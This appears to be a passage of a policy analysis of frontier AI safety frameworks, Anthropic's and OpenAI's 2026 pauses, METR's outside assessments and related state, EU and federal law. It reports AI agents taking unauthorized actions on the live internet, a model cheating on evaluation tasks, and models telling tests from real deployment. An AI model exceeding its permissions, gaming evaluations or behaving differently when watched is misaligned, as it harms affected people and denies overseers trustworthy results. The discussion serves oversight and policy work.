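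Meanwhile, Anthropic amended its prospectus on November 2 to warn investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and again on November 10 to say that it had met it. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

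METR may have pushed Anthropic toward this determination, although Anthropic was already warning investors three days before METR published. The share sale on November 19 gave Anthropic another reason to disclose it, because leaving something important out of a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic reported in the prospectus that it had met one of its main safety thresholds, and Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

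### What the November determination requires

Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Those implications are hard to determine from the RSP because the threshold can concern the company's pace of progress, while some of the duties attached to it concern individual models.

To meet the threshold, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling, so an expectation is enough. This makes sense because benchmarks reveal faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, and a company that waited for them would react late. Once the threshold is met, the plans Anthropic made for that level take effect, including an outside review of a risk report.

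It is less clear when that outside review becomes compulsory. Version 3.0 required it when a model had crossed the threshold and the public report left out important information. On a narrow reading, Anthropic hasn't built such a model and owes no review until it does. A broader reading is that the company has already met the threshold, so its next heavily redacted report needs an outside reviewer.

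The broader reading makes more sense, because Anthropic counts expected progress to give itself time to prepare, and it would lose much of that time if the review had to wait for the model. The choice of reading would matter if Anthropic wanted to refuse a review. Otherwise it may make little practical difference, because METR reviewed parts of the August report anyway and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review. The next risk report should appear by the end of February 2027.

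Anthropic's promises to delay, in Appendix A, are easier to apply. The promise for when Anthropic is in the lead can cover an expected model, but Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one.

That evidence would be hard to get. METR judged in June that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, but OpenAI could be well below that level and still be past Anthropic's lower threshold. Companies also hide the relevant data from one another. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to remove information that could speed up other developers. If its competitors are equally careful, no company can easily establish that it is ahead.

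Anthropic's promise to match rivals' protections probably doesn't apply either, because after the incidents of July and September, few people would say OpenAI had the danger under control. So Appendix A most likely doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything, which leaves only Anthropic's statement that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

The result might have been very different under version 2.2, the policy in force a year earlier, because Anthropic would have needed security against state-backed hackers or a way around that requirement, such as its old competitor clause. (The requirement also applied to models, so a determination based on expectations might not have triggered it immediately.)

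### The delayed training run and the two-week wait

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns general patterns from a huge amount of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to address safety and security concerns and that, according to Amodei, no incident had prompted it.

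Of the year's four main pauses, only this one came soon after a threshold and wasn't attributed to a recent accident. It is therefore the most likely case of Anthropic acting on its framework, even if Appendix A didn't oblige it to. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as a demonstration of the principles he wants in legislation. How much Anthropic loses by pausing depends on when it would otherwise have been ready to start, and on whether its rivals keep training in the meantime. It can still sell its existing models.

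Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. He described this rule as a small first step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

Waiting 14 days to use a new model sets research back only slightly for now. If the model made research 10 percent faster, Anthropic would lose the equivalent of about 1.4 days of work by waiting. That loss would rise to 14 days if the model doubled the speed of research. The rule would therefore set research back more as models improved, and Anthropic would be more tempted to drop it just when it started to matter.

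The rule isn't part of the RSP, which Anthropic last amended in July, so the company could drop it without changing its framework. Amodei wrote that he hoped to formalize the new measures over time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider would need to see what happens inside Anthropic to check whether it observes its 14-day wait. In September, Amodei committed the company to giving outside experts, called embedded evaluators, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had begun working with them by the end of November.

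The terms of METR's work with Anthropic changed quickly. For an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 published on September 1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one staff member and ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but made no redactions.

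For the November assessment, METR had access to data on training runs and computing power, forecasts for a future model and interviews with relevant staff. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

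Readers therefore know what METR concluded, but largely have to trust its reasoning. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for this work. That helps, although METR depends on the companies for access. METR also seems to influence what the companies publish. After reviewing Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines of METR's updated review.

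METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gives the most detailed account of METR's access to OpenAI. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning, a version with fewer restrictions and information about incidents inside the company. In return, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish. METR says this process didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to mistake the evaluation for robust formal oversight.

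It would be unfair to conclude from this that OpenAI is much less open than Anthropic, because the June evaluation came months before Anthropic offered METR better terms. As late as October, Anthropic still had a veto over some of METR's work. A fairer comparison would use an assessment of OpenAI from the same period as METR's November report.

The June evaluation also shows that good access doesn't guarantee a clear answer. METR estimates the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither number reliable. It judged that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, relying partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

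None of METR's accounts of this work mentions a power to stop a training run or a release. An embedded evaluator could in principle reveal that a company had broken a promise to pause, which outsiders could not have established in August. But the evaluator would need permission to publish this, and the company could use its redaction rights to block publication if the run's existence was secret.

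### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

There is much less evidence about the other large American developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used internally. xAI didn't take part, but it has given METR access to its models for other work.

In the summer, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies within hours. Nolan mentions no similar endorsement from Google or Meta.

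When Nolan wrote on September 2, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed pauses. Lotz, writing on November 30, also mentions delays only at those two. Google, Meta and xAI may have slowed down without announcing it, or they may not have had comparable accidents. If they continued at full speed, OpenAI and Anthropic lost some time relative to them. That would count against the strongest version of the competition argument, in which no company will accept a disadvantage that its rivals avoid.

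### Why Anthropic paused after dropping its promise

Anthropic withdrew its general pause commitment in February and had paused some training by September. Supporters of the withdrawal could say it worked as intended, since Anthropic could still pause when pausing would help. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and says he wants to slow it down.

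Practical reasons are enough to explain Anthropic's summer pause, whether or not conviction played a part. Its agents had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet, and it had to repair its test environments before it could safely continue. OpenAI did much the same after its own incident, although its framework was different and still included a promise to halt. A company with no framework might have reacted the same way. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a nonprofit that works on AI standards, welcomed the pauses but objected to "ad-hoc decisions to slow down". He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.

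Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public, which may have added to the pressure. Nolan suggests that they were competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers left. Another break-in just before a share sale could also have been very costly. The sale is a weaker explanation for the delay that Anthropic announced on November 30, because the company had already sold its shares and a delay was more likely to worry investors than attract them. A skeptic could answer that the risk of worrying investors was a good reason to wait until after the sale to announce the delay.

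The prospect of legislation explains the November measures better. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions on AI were growing. Amodei announced the delay in the same essay as his legislative proposals, and OpenAI's leaders published theirs later that day. A company that wants a law to slow everyone down is more persuasive if it has slowed down first. That makes the delay a signal, though one that required a greater sacrifice than the essay did. Amodei could sincerely believe that slowing down is necessary and also hope to impress legislators.

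Mowshowitz had promised in the spring to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever took an extended pause that significantly hurt the company. A few weeks in the summer, when OpenAI had also stopped some of its training, would hardly qualify, but a delay that lasted well into 2027 while competitors kept training might meet his condition.

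## Whether the differences can be compared like the arms of an experiment

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer of 2026, after similar accidents and under quite different rules. Two companies are too few to show whether the rules made any difference. But twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025, and a regulator might hope to compare them the way medical researchers compare the arms of a trial, which are groups of patients on different drugs. The frameworks' texts are the easiest to compare, and several groups have already graded them.

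### How the texts score

Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in the March 2026 version of their study. The criteria adapt practices from dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. One criterion, for example, is whether a company states how much risk it will accept from each kind of danger. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50 percent on one it covers with important gaps, and 100 percent on one it covers in an exemplary way. Firm promises score higher than statements about what a company may do.

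Overall scores run from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. A company that took the best provision from its peers on every criterion would score 51 percent, almost three times the median. (The study also gives this figure as 54 percent. The discrepancy comes from the area of risk analysis, where one table puts the best attainable score at 28 percent and another at 39. The higher figures look right, because 28 is simply OpenAI's own score in that area, and other companies beat OpenAI on some of the criteria.)

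The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard. Even the best combination of existing terms scores only slightly above 50 percent. If that combination counted as 100 percent, Anthropic would score 63 percent and the median company 33 percent.

The weights matter too. This table gives six companies' scores in percent, and the last column shows the effect of leaving out governance.

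| Company | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 20 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 11 | 20 | 23 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

If governance were left out of the scoring, OpenAI would lead and G42 would fall from third place to fifth. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study, discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Even scrupulous graders will tend to favor a framework their organization helped write, because the same ideas about good practice shaped both the framework and the grading.

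A high score also doesn't mean that a term is good. Stelling and colleagues checked whether frameworks describe the right processes, not whether those processes would work. A company could score well by defining its thresholds precisely, even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model.

### What low and scattered scores suggest

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Naver promises to retest its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, G42 promises annual outside audits, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills.

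If frameworks are early prototypes, they should look roughly like this, with each company working out some parts and neglecting others. The low median would then mean only that most of them are unfinished. But prototypes are useful because others can copy what works, and companies have copied little in governance, where the best attainable score is 75 percent and the median is 20. Banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies don't need experiments to discover them. The case for designed variation is stronger in risk analysis, where even the best combination scores only 39 percent and it may be that nobody yet knows how to do much better.

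Stelling and colleagues mention another possible reason why smaller companies sometimes promise more, which is that they face less pressure to carry out what they write. That would fit the signaling explanation, since it is easier to make a promise you don't expect to have to keep soon. However, Cohere, Naver and Magic were also some way behind the frontier and have the three lowest scores, so being behind evidently doesn't lead every company to promise more.

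If competition explains the differences, terms that constrain a company should be rarer than terms that describe its procedures. The scores fit this quite well. Ten of the twelve frameworks score at least 50 percent for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. None includes a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and none has a proper numerical standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for people trying to get around them. But a company that mainly wanted to look careful would make the same choices, so this pattern can't distinguish competition from signaling.

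Changes over time are more informative. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, and both lost marks on several criteria. xAI often changed "would" to "may" when describing what it would do. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with the "appropriate governance function" and dropped an example that had put the threshold for AI research at twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Neither company published reasons for these changes. The companies seem more to be weakening their commitments than learning, though two revisions are a small sample and a company can make its text vaguer while improving what it does.

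### A second set of graders

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba had not published frameworks, but each got a D-, partly because reviewers gave them credit for their safety teams. xAI therefore scored a third of a letter grade higher than two companies with no published framework.

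Both sets of graders put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but this agreement is less significant than it seems because the Institute took its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied underlying evidence, although the Institute's own reviewers did the grading. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta made more explicit commitments, while the Institute's reviewers ranked Google DeepMind higher. AI Lab Watch, an earlier rating project that looked at companies' practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

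The Institute's overall grades also depend on other choices. One indicator is whether a company answered the Institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. A company could improve on both without changing any safeguards, though they may still be good indicators. Reviewers could also weight the indicators within an area as they liked.

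Anthropic's overall grade was C+ both before and after it withdrew its general pause commitment. One reviewer complained that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic still had the best grade for its framework. Improvements elsewhere may have offset the loss. Even so, if published grades are one way to penalize a company for withdrawing a promise, the penalty here was very small.

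None of these grades measures whether a framework prevents harm. Bengio and colleagues consider the effectiveness of frameworks uncertain, and their *International AI Safety Report* notes that most AI risk management is still voluntary. To find out which terms work, someone would have to link differences between frameworks to differences in results.

### What a fair comparison would need

An experiment needs treatments that are clearly different from each other. In METR's counts from December 2025, some frameworks had conditions for halting release, some for halting development, some for both and one for neither. A researcher testing the two kinds of halt would use the same four groups. But OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks were in the same group even though the two companies would halt under very different conditions, so that group combines two different treatments.

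The frameworks in each group also differ in dozens of other terms. Just four yes-or-no terms allow 16 combinations, so twelve frameworks are too few to isolate the effects of 65 criteria. And when all twelve include a term, as they do with accountability, there is no framework without it to compare them with.

AI companies choose their own terms, whereas researchers in a drug trial assign treatments at random so that the patients in each group are otherwise similar. A company's reasons for choosing a term may also affect its safety record. In a hypothetical industry, half of the developers are careful and have a 4 percent chance of a serious incident each year, and the other half are careless and have a 12 percent chance. A strict clause doesn't change either group's risk, but 80 percent of the careful developers adopt it and only 20 percent of the careless ones do. Developers with the clause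 would then have an average risk of 5.6 percent (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12) and those without it 10.4 percent, so the clause would appear to cut the risk almost in half.

A simple comparison can also make a program look worse than it is. The chemical industry's voluntary program attracted the dirtier companies, so it would have looked harmful. King and Lenox could partly correct for this with emissions records, which have no equivalent for AI.

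The treatment also has to stay the same long enough to have an effect. Anthropic replaced four versions of its RSP between February 24 and July 8, 2026, so each lasted just under five weeks on average. OpenAI kept the same framework from April 2025 but changed its practices considerably, so its treatment changed too, though this is harder to see.

Changes to a framework are particularly damaging to the comparison when they depend on the results. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published that August, omitted the specific thresholds. This would be like moving patients out of a trial group when their symptoms got worse. The thresholds were only in a draft, so xAI may not have broken a promise, but nobody can now learn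 what would have happened if it had applied them.

### Looking for a shared measure of results

Several organizations now test different companies' models in the same way. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300.

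Anthropic and OpenAI also had the two highest scores for their texts, but this is weak evidence that better frameworks produce better safeguards. Four companies form six possible pairs, so a random pair would match the top two texts one time in six. Even if the connection is real, the text may not be the cause. A company that employs many safety researchers will probably write a more detailed framework and build stronger safeguards, and it would have the safeguards even if it never published the framework.

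Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted FAR.AI's attacks but did badly when METR and OpenAI tested its own conduct. Its successor, Astra, behaved far better in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was the same for both models, so its published text can't explain the difference between them.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on answering harmless requests as well as on refusing harmful ones. Scoring both is sensible, because a model that refused everything would be safe from misuse but useless. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) describes another project, which found large differences in how models behave when they act on their own.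 Models with openly available weights did worst. Whether a company releases its weights affects both its results and the kind of framework it can accept, so a comparison of frameworks would have to allow for this too.

All these projects measure models. They can show that one company's safeguards are weaker than another's, but a law that copied the better company's framework wouldn't necessarily reproduce its safeguards. The tests may also miss how models behave in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, and a model that does so could score well on an index and still be dangerous.

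### When one company's policy changes another's results

AI companies often affect each other, whereas in a drug trial one patient's pill normally has no effect on another patient. Suppose two companies each have 10 misuse incidents a year, and one of them introduces a strict filter. Eight of its attackers switch to the other company's model and succeed there, so the first company now has 2 incidents and the second has 18. Comparing the two would suggest that the filter prevents almost 90 percent of incidents, although the total is still 20.

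Spillovers can also hide a real benefit. If a company publishes a good method and its rivals adopt it, everyone's record improves and the inventor no longer looks better than the rest. Competitor clauses may also allow companies to lower their safeguards when a rival lowers its own. The rival's framework would then cause some of the incidents that count against the other companies.

Researchers sometimes deal with this problem by comparing groups that have little contact, such as distant towns. There is no obvious way to do that with AI developers, because they sell to the same customers, recruit the same people and face many of the same attackers.

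### How long it would take to count accidents

Accidents are also too rare. Take two groups of developers with different frameworks, where each developer in one group has a 10 percent chance of a serious incident each year and each developer in the other has a 5 percent chance. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and a 20 percent risk of missing one that does. The standard formula gives the number of developer-years, *n*, that each group would need:

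*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the two accepted risks of error. The next part measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the difference the researchers want to detect. With six developers in each group, 430 developer-years would take about 72 years to accumulate.

Three years of data would provide only 18 developer-years per group. The riskier group would have no incidents about 15 percent of the time. About 40 percent of the time, it would have no more incidents than the safer group, even though its developers were twice as likely to have an incident.

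Catastrophes should be much rarer than this. If the yearly rates were 1 percent and 0.5 percent, each group would need about 4,700 developer-years, or nearly 780 years with six developers.

These estimates are also optimistic, because they treat every developer-year as independent. Some companies will consistently be more careful than others, so a tenth year of data from the same company adds less than a first year from a new one. If such lasting differences accounted for a tenth of the variation in incidents, each group would need more than 43 companies however long the study lasted, and there aren't that many frontier developers in the world.

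Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. Waiting for accident statistics isn't a realistic way to judge frameworks, and it would mean letting people be harmed to collect the data.

More frequent events are easier to study. If two safeguards failed in 10 percent and 5 percent of attempted attacks, a testing team would need about 430 attempts on each by the same formula, which it could make fairly quickly. A developer could run a proper experiment by randomly assigning test attacks to two versions of a safeguard on the same model. The results would be good evidence about the safeguard, but they wouldn't show which framework leads companies to adopt good safeguards, because each company has only one framework, however many attacks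 the testers try.

### What regulators can learn from single cases

A single company's experience can show whether anyone can apply a threshold. METR's range for the speedup at Anthropic, roughly 1.3 to 3, included the threshold of 2, so the rule should specify which end of the range counts. Anthropic would have met the threshold if only the upper end had to pass 2. If the lower end had to pass 2, the central estimate would have to reach about 3.1, assuming the range kept its proportions.

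Single cases are also informative about cost. OpenAI's estimate of the computing power that monitoring takes gives legislators a figure to start from, although another company's costs could be quite different. FAR.AI has gone further and proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards that consists entirely of defenses that developers already run in their products. If one company sells a model with a given defense, its rivals can hardly claim that the defense is impossible. (They could still argue that it would be too expensive for a smaller company.)

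Safety filters can burden users by blocking harmless requests. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and a filter wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of harmless requests, it will block about 100 harmless requests for every dangerous one it could catch. These numbers are invented, but a developer could measure the real ones on its own traffic, and a regulator could decide whether the added protection justified blocking that many harmless requests.

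Outsiders can check some promises much more easily than others. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Anyone could see that the card was missing. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. A promise about security may be more important than one to publish a document, but a regulator can do little with it without an inspector who can go inside the company. Even inspectors may not be able to share what they find, as happened to METR when Anthropic redacted much of its evidence.

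One case can also show how a clause fails. OpenAI's promise to halt work on a Critical model didn't require a halt when the company confirmed Astra's rating, because by then it had judged the safeguards good enough. A drafter could fix this by starting the duty when a company can no longer rule out the rating, which in Astra's case was almost four weeks earlier.

A single case can't show how often something happens, and the known cases aren't typical. Many involve OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because they have disclosed more about their pauses and let METR see more of their work. If a regulator ranked frameworks by the number of known failures, those of the companies that revealed the most might well come last.

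## What laws have taken from the frameworks and what each reading recommends

Legislators began writing safety frameworks into law before anyone knew which terms worked. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules for the most capable models. All three call for a developer to have a framework and follow it, but they let the developer decide much of its content.

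### What the laws copied and what they left open

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers the topics listed in the law. The topics are nearly the same as those in existing frameworks: thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights, outside assessment, internal governance and responses to incidents. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It doesn't specify how capable a model must be before it poses that risk.

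When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other companies already followed.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025, the RAISE Act, which would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended version she signed on March 27, 2026 has no such ban. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as closely tracking California's law. The final act also lacks the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But a dedicated office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, which takes effect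 on January 1, 2027.

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the code, so it has to assess manipulation for its European regulator even though it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Signatories must also define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable under criteria they write themselves.

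| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, for at least the four named dangers |
| Penalty for departing from one's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | No separate fine, but breaches of the AI Act can cost 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
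| Revisions | Allowed; the developer publishes a justification of material changes within 30 days | Largely as in California | Allowed; the developer explains each change and sends the new text to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
| Competitor clauses | Not prohibited | Not prohibited | No exception for careless rivals, but developers could try to write one into their test of acceptability |

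The two states' laws still allow competitor clauses because a company that uses one is still following its framework. California's definition of catastrophic risk is a small obstacle, since it excludes information that is already public in similar form only if the source is something other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore leave a danger out of its assessment if a textbook already poses it, but not if a rival's model does. The definition doesn't restrict what the developer may decide to do about the risk.

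### How a duty to keep promises changes the promises

Under SB 53, two companies with very different thresholds can both comply, because the state compares each company's conduct with its own framework. This preserves whatever variety exists among the frameworks. It also gives companies a reason not to copy a rival's stricter term, since a company that adopts the term can be fined for breaking it.

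The same rule rewards vague wording. If OpenAI put its promise to "halt further development" into the framework it files under California law and then kept developing, the state could show a violation. If Anthropic filed its statement that it "would strongly consider pausing", the state would have to show that Anthropic hadn't considered it strongly enough. The $1 million fine is only about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company the law covers. But a company's lawyers will also worry about bad publicity and private lawsuits that cite the violation, and vague wording avoids all three.

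Companies do seem to have responded in this way. OpenAI left its promise to halt out of the document it wrote for regulators. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin, in criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, calls it weaker than the RSP and says it has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the separate document as necessary for flexibility. His defense is reasonable, because a company that could be fined for missing any ambitious goal would publish fewer of them, but it means that the law applies to the document with the fewest promises.

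Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026 shows how little the rule on revisions requires. The commitment was in the RSP, so changing it didn't change the compliance document. Even if the RSP had been the compliance document, Anthropic would only have had to publish a justification, which it did anyway. A company could also drop a promise, release the model that the promise would have held back, and publish its justification up to 30 days later.

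### What each reading recommends

If regulators treat the differences between frameworks as policy alternatives, they should let the differences continue for a while and collect the results in a common form. Each company would keep its own threshold but report the date on which its tests could no longer rule out that a model had crossed it, the safeguards it had on that day, how long the remaining work took and what it cost. A regulator could also describe the same hypothetical model to every company and ask how each framework would classify it. The answers would show things that are hard to see in the texts, such as whether OpenAI and Microsoft mean the same thing by "critical".

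The law would then need to set a date by which the regulator chooses among the alternatives, as in Callander and Harstad's policy tournament. Otherwise, companies could keep varying their terms indefinitely without anyone learning from them. Accidents are too rare to compare, so the regulator would have to choose mostly on the basis of which terms companies could apply and afford.

A regulator that thought the terms were signals would give companies no credit for the wording of their frameworks. It would spend its money on inspectors, protected channels for employees and tests of safeguards that outsiders can't normally see. It would also make promises harder to withdraw. In the earlier invented example of costly signals, being believed safe was worth 10 to a company, and there was an even chance that a threshold would bind. If it did, the careless company would lose 30 by waiting and the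 safety-minded one would lose 6. Suppose the penalty for withdrawing the promise is *R*. The careless company then expects to lose half of *R* or half of 30, whichever is less. Once *R* is above 20, that expected loss exceeds the benefit of 10, and the company stops making the promise. The safety-minded company expects to lose at most 3, so it still makes the promise. A large enough penalty for withdrawal would therefore make the promise evidence that a company is safety-minded.

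A law could make weakening a safety framework cost a company money without imposing a fine. It could delay any weakening for six months, or apply it only to models whose training hadn't started when the company announced the change.

If companies are in a race, the remedy is a minimum standard that binds all of them. In the game where a company gets 4 for waiving a safeguard alone and 3 if both companies keep theirs, a fine of more than 1 makes keeping the safeguard the better choice whatever the rival does. That assumes the regulator detects every waiver. If it catches only half, the fine has to be more than 2, and if it catches one in ten, more than 10. A minimum standard depends on inspection almost as much as the response to signaling does. It also has to cover every company that could take customers from those that comply.

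These remedies can conflict. A minimum reduces the variety that regulators might learn from, and a penalty for revisions discourages companies from correcting mistakes. Penalizing only revisions that weaken a framework would help, but someone would have to decide which revisions do. Anthropic's longer testing interval, for example, looked like a weakening but may have led to better tests.

### A duty to pause, under all three readings

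Suppose a legislator is considering one clause, which requires developers to stop work on a model if it reaches a dangerous threshold before its safeguards are ready.

A legislator who considered the frameworks genuine alternatives would let each company set its own threshold and response. One might halt training, another might restrict internal use, and a third might continue under heavier monitoring. The law would require companies to report what they did and what happened. After several cases, the regulator might find that restricting internal use was nearly as protective as halting training and cost much less. Or it might find that companies couldn't reliably keep staff from using a restricted model.

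On the signaling reading, whether the company stops matters much more than how it words its promise. An outsider would have to judge whether the model had crossed the threshold and see records of how the company used its chips. The company also couldn't be allowed to rewrite its rule while the question was open, as xAI did with its draft thresholds in 2025.

A legislator worried about a race would set one threshold for all developers and require any that reached it to stop until they had specified safeguards in place. Anthropic's argument for dropping its unilateral promise would then no longer apply, at least among companies subject to the law. But the legislator could choose the wrong threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether AI research becomes critical at two or five times the normal speed of progress, and nobody has good evidence for either number.

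The readings differ on who should set the threshold and whether a pause should be compulsory, but they support much of the same procedure. A company should notify an outside body as soon as it can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. The rule in force on the day of the notice should apply to that model until the question is settled, and an outsider should check what the company does in the meantime. This would give regulators comparable cases to learn from, deter empty promises and let rivals see that a company had stopped. It would also leave the legislator with little to undo if the chosen reading turned out to be wrong.

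None of the state laws requires this. SB 53 requires companies to give the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months, so a company could find a possible threshold crossing early in a quarter and report it only after the matter was over.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July 2026. The bill copies much from California's law, including the duty to comply with one's own framework, thresholds that each developer identifies, and 30 days to justify a material change. It raises the maximum penalty by counting each day of a violation separately, at up to $1 million a day.

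The bill's larger additions address weak frameworks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them every year. Companies with at least $1 billion in recent AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue would need an annual audit of whether they had followed their frameworks. These audits would have the same flaw as SB 53, because a company can easily follow a vague framework.

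But companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether the framework is *adequate*. Under the bill, a framework is adequate if it keeps a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. This would make vague promises less useful, because an evaluator could report that a framework was too weak even if the company complied with it perfectly.

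The evaluators would see unredacted material and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't edit it first. They could lose their licenses if a model they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had pointed out the problem and the company had ignored them. That risk would give them some reason to be strict, even though the developer pays them.

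Companies might not have to comply with these provisions for a long time. If the Under Secretary licensed the first evaluator on the day the licensing rules were due, companies would have until about 18 months after enactment to hire one.

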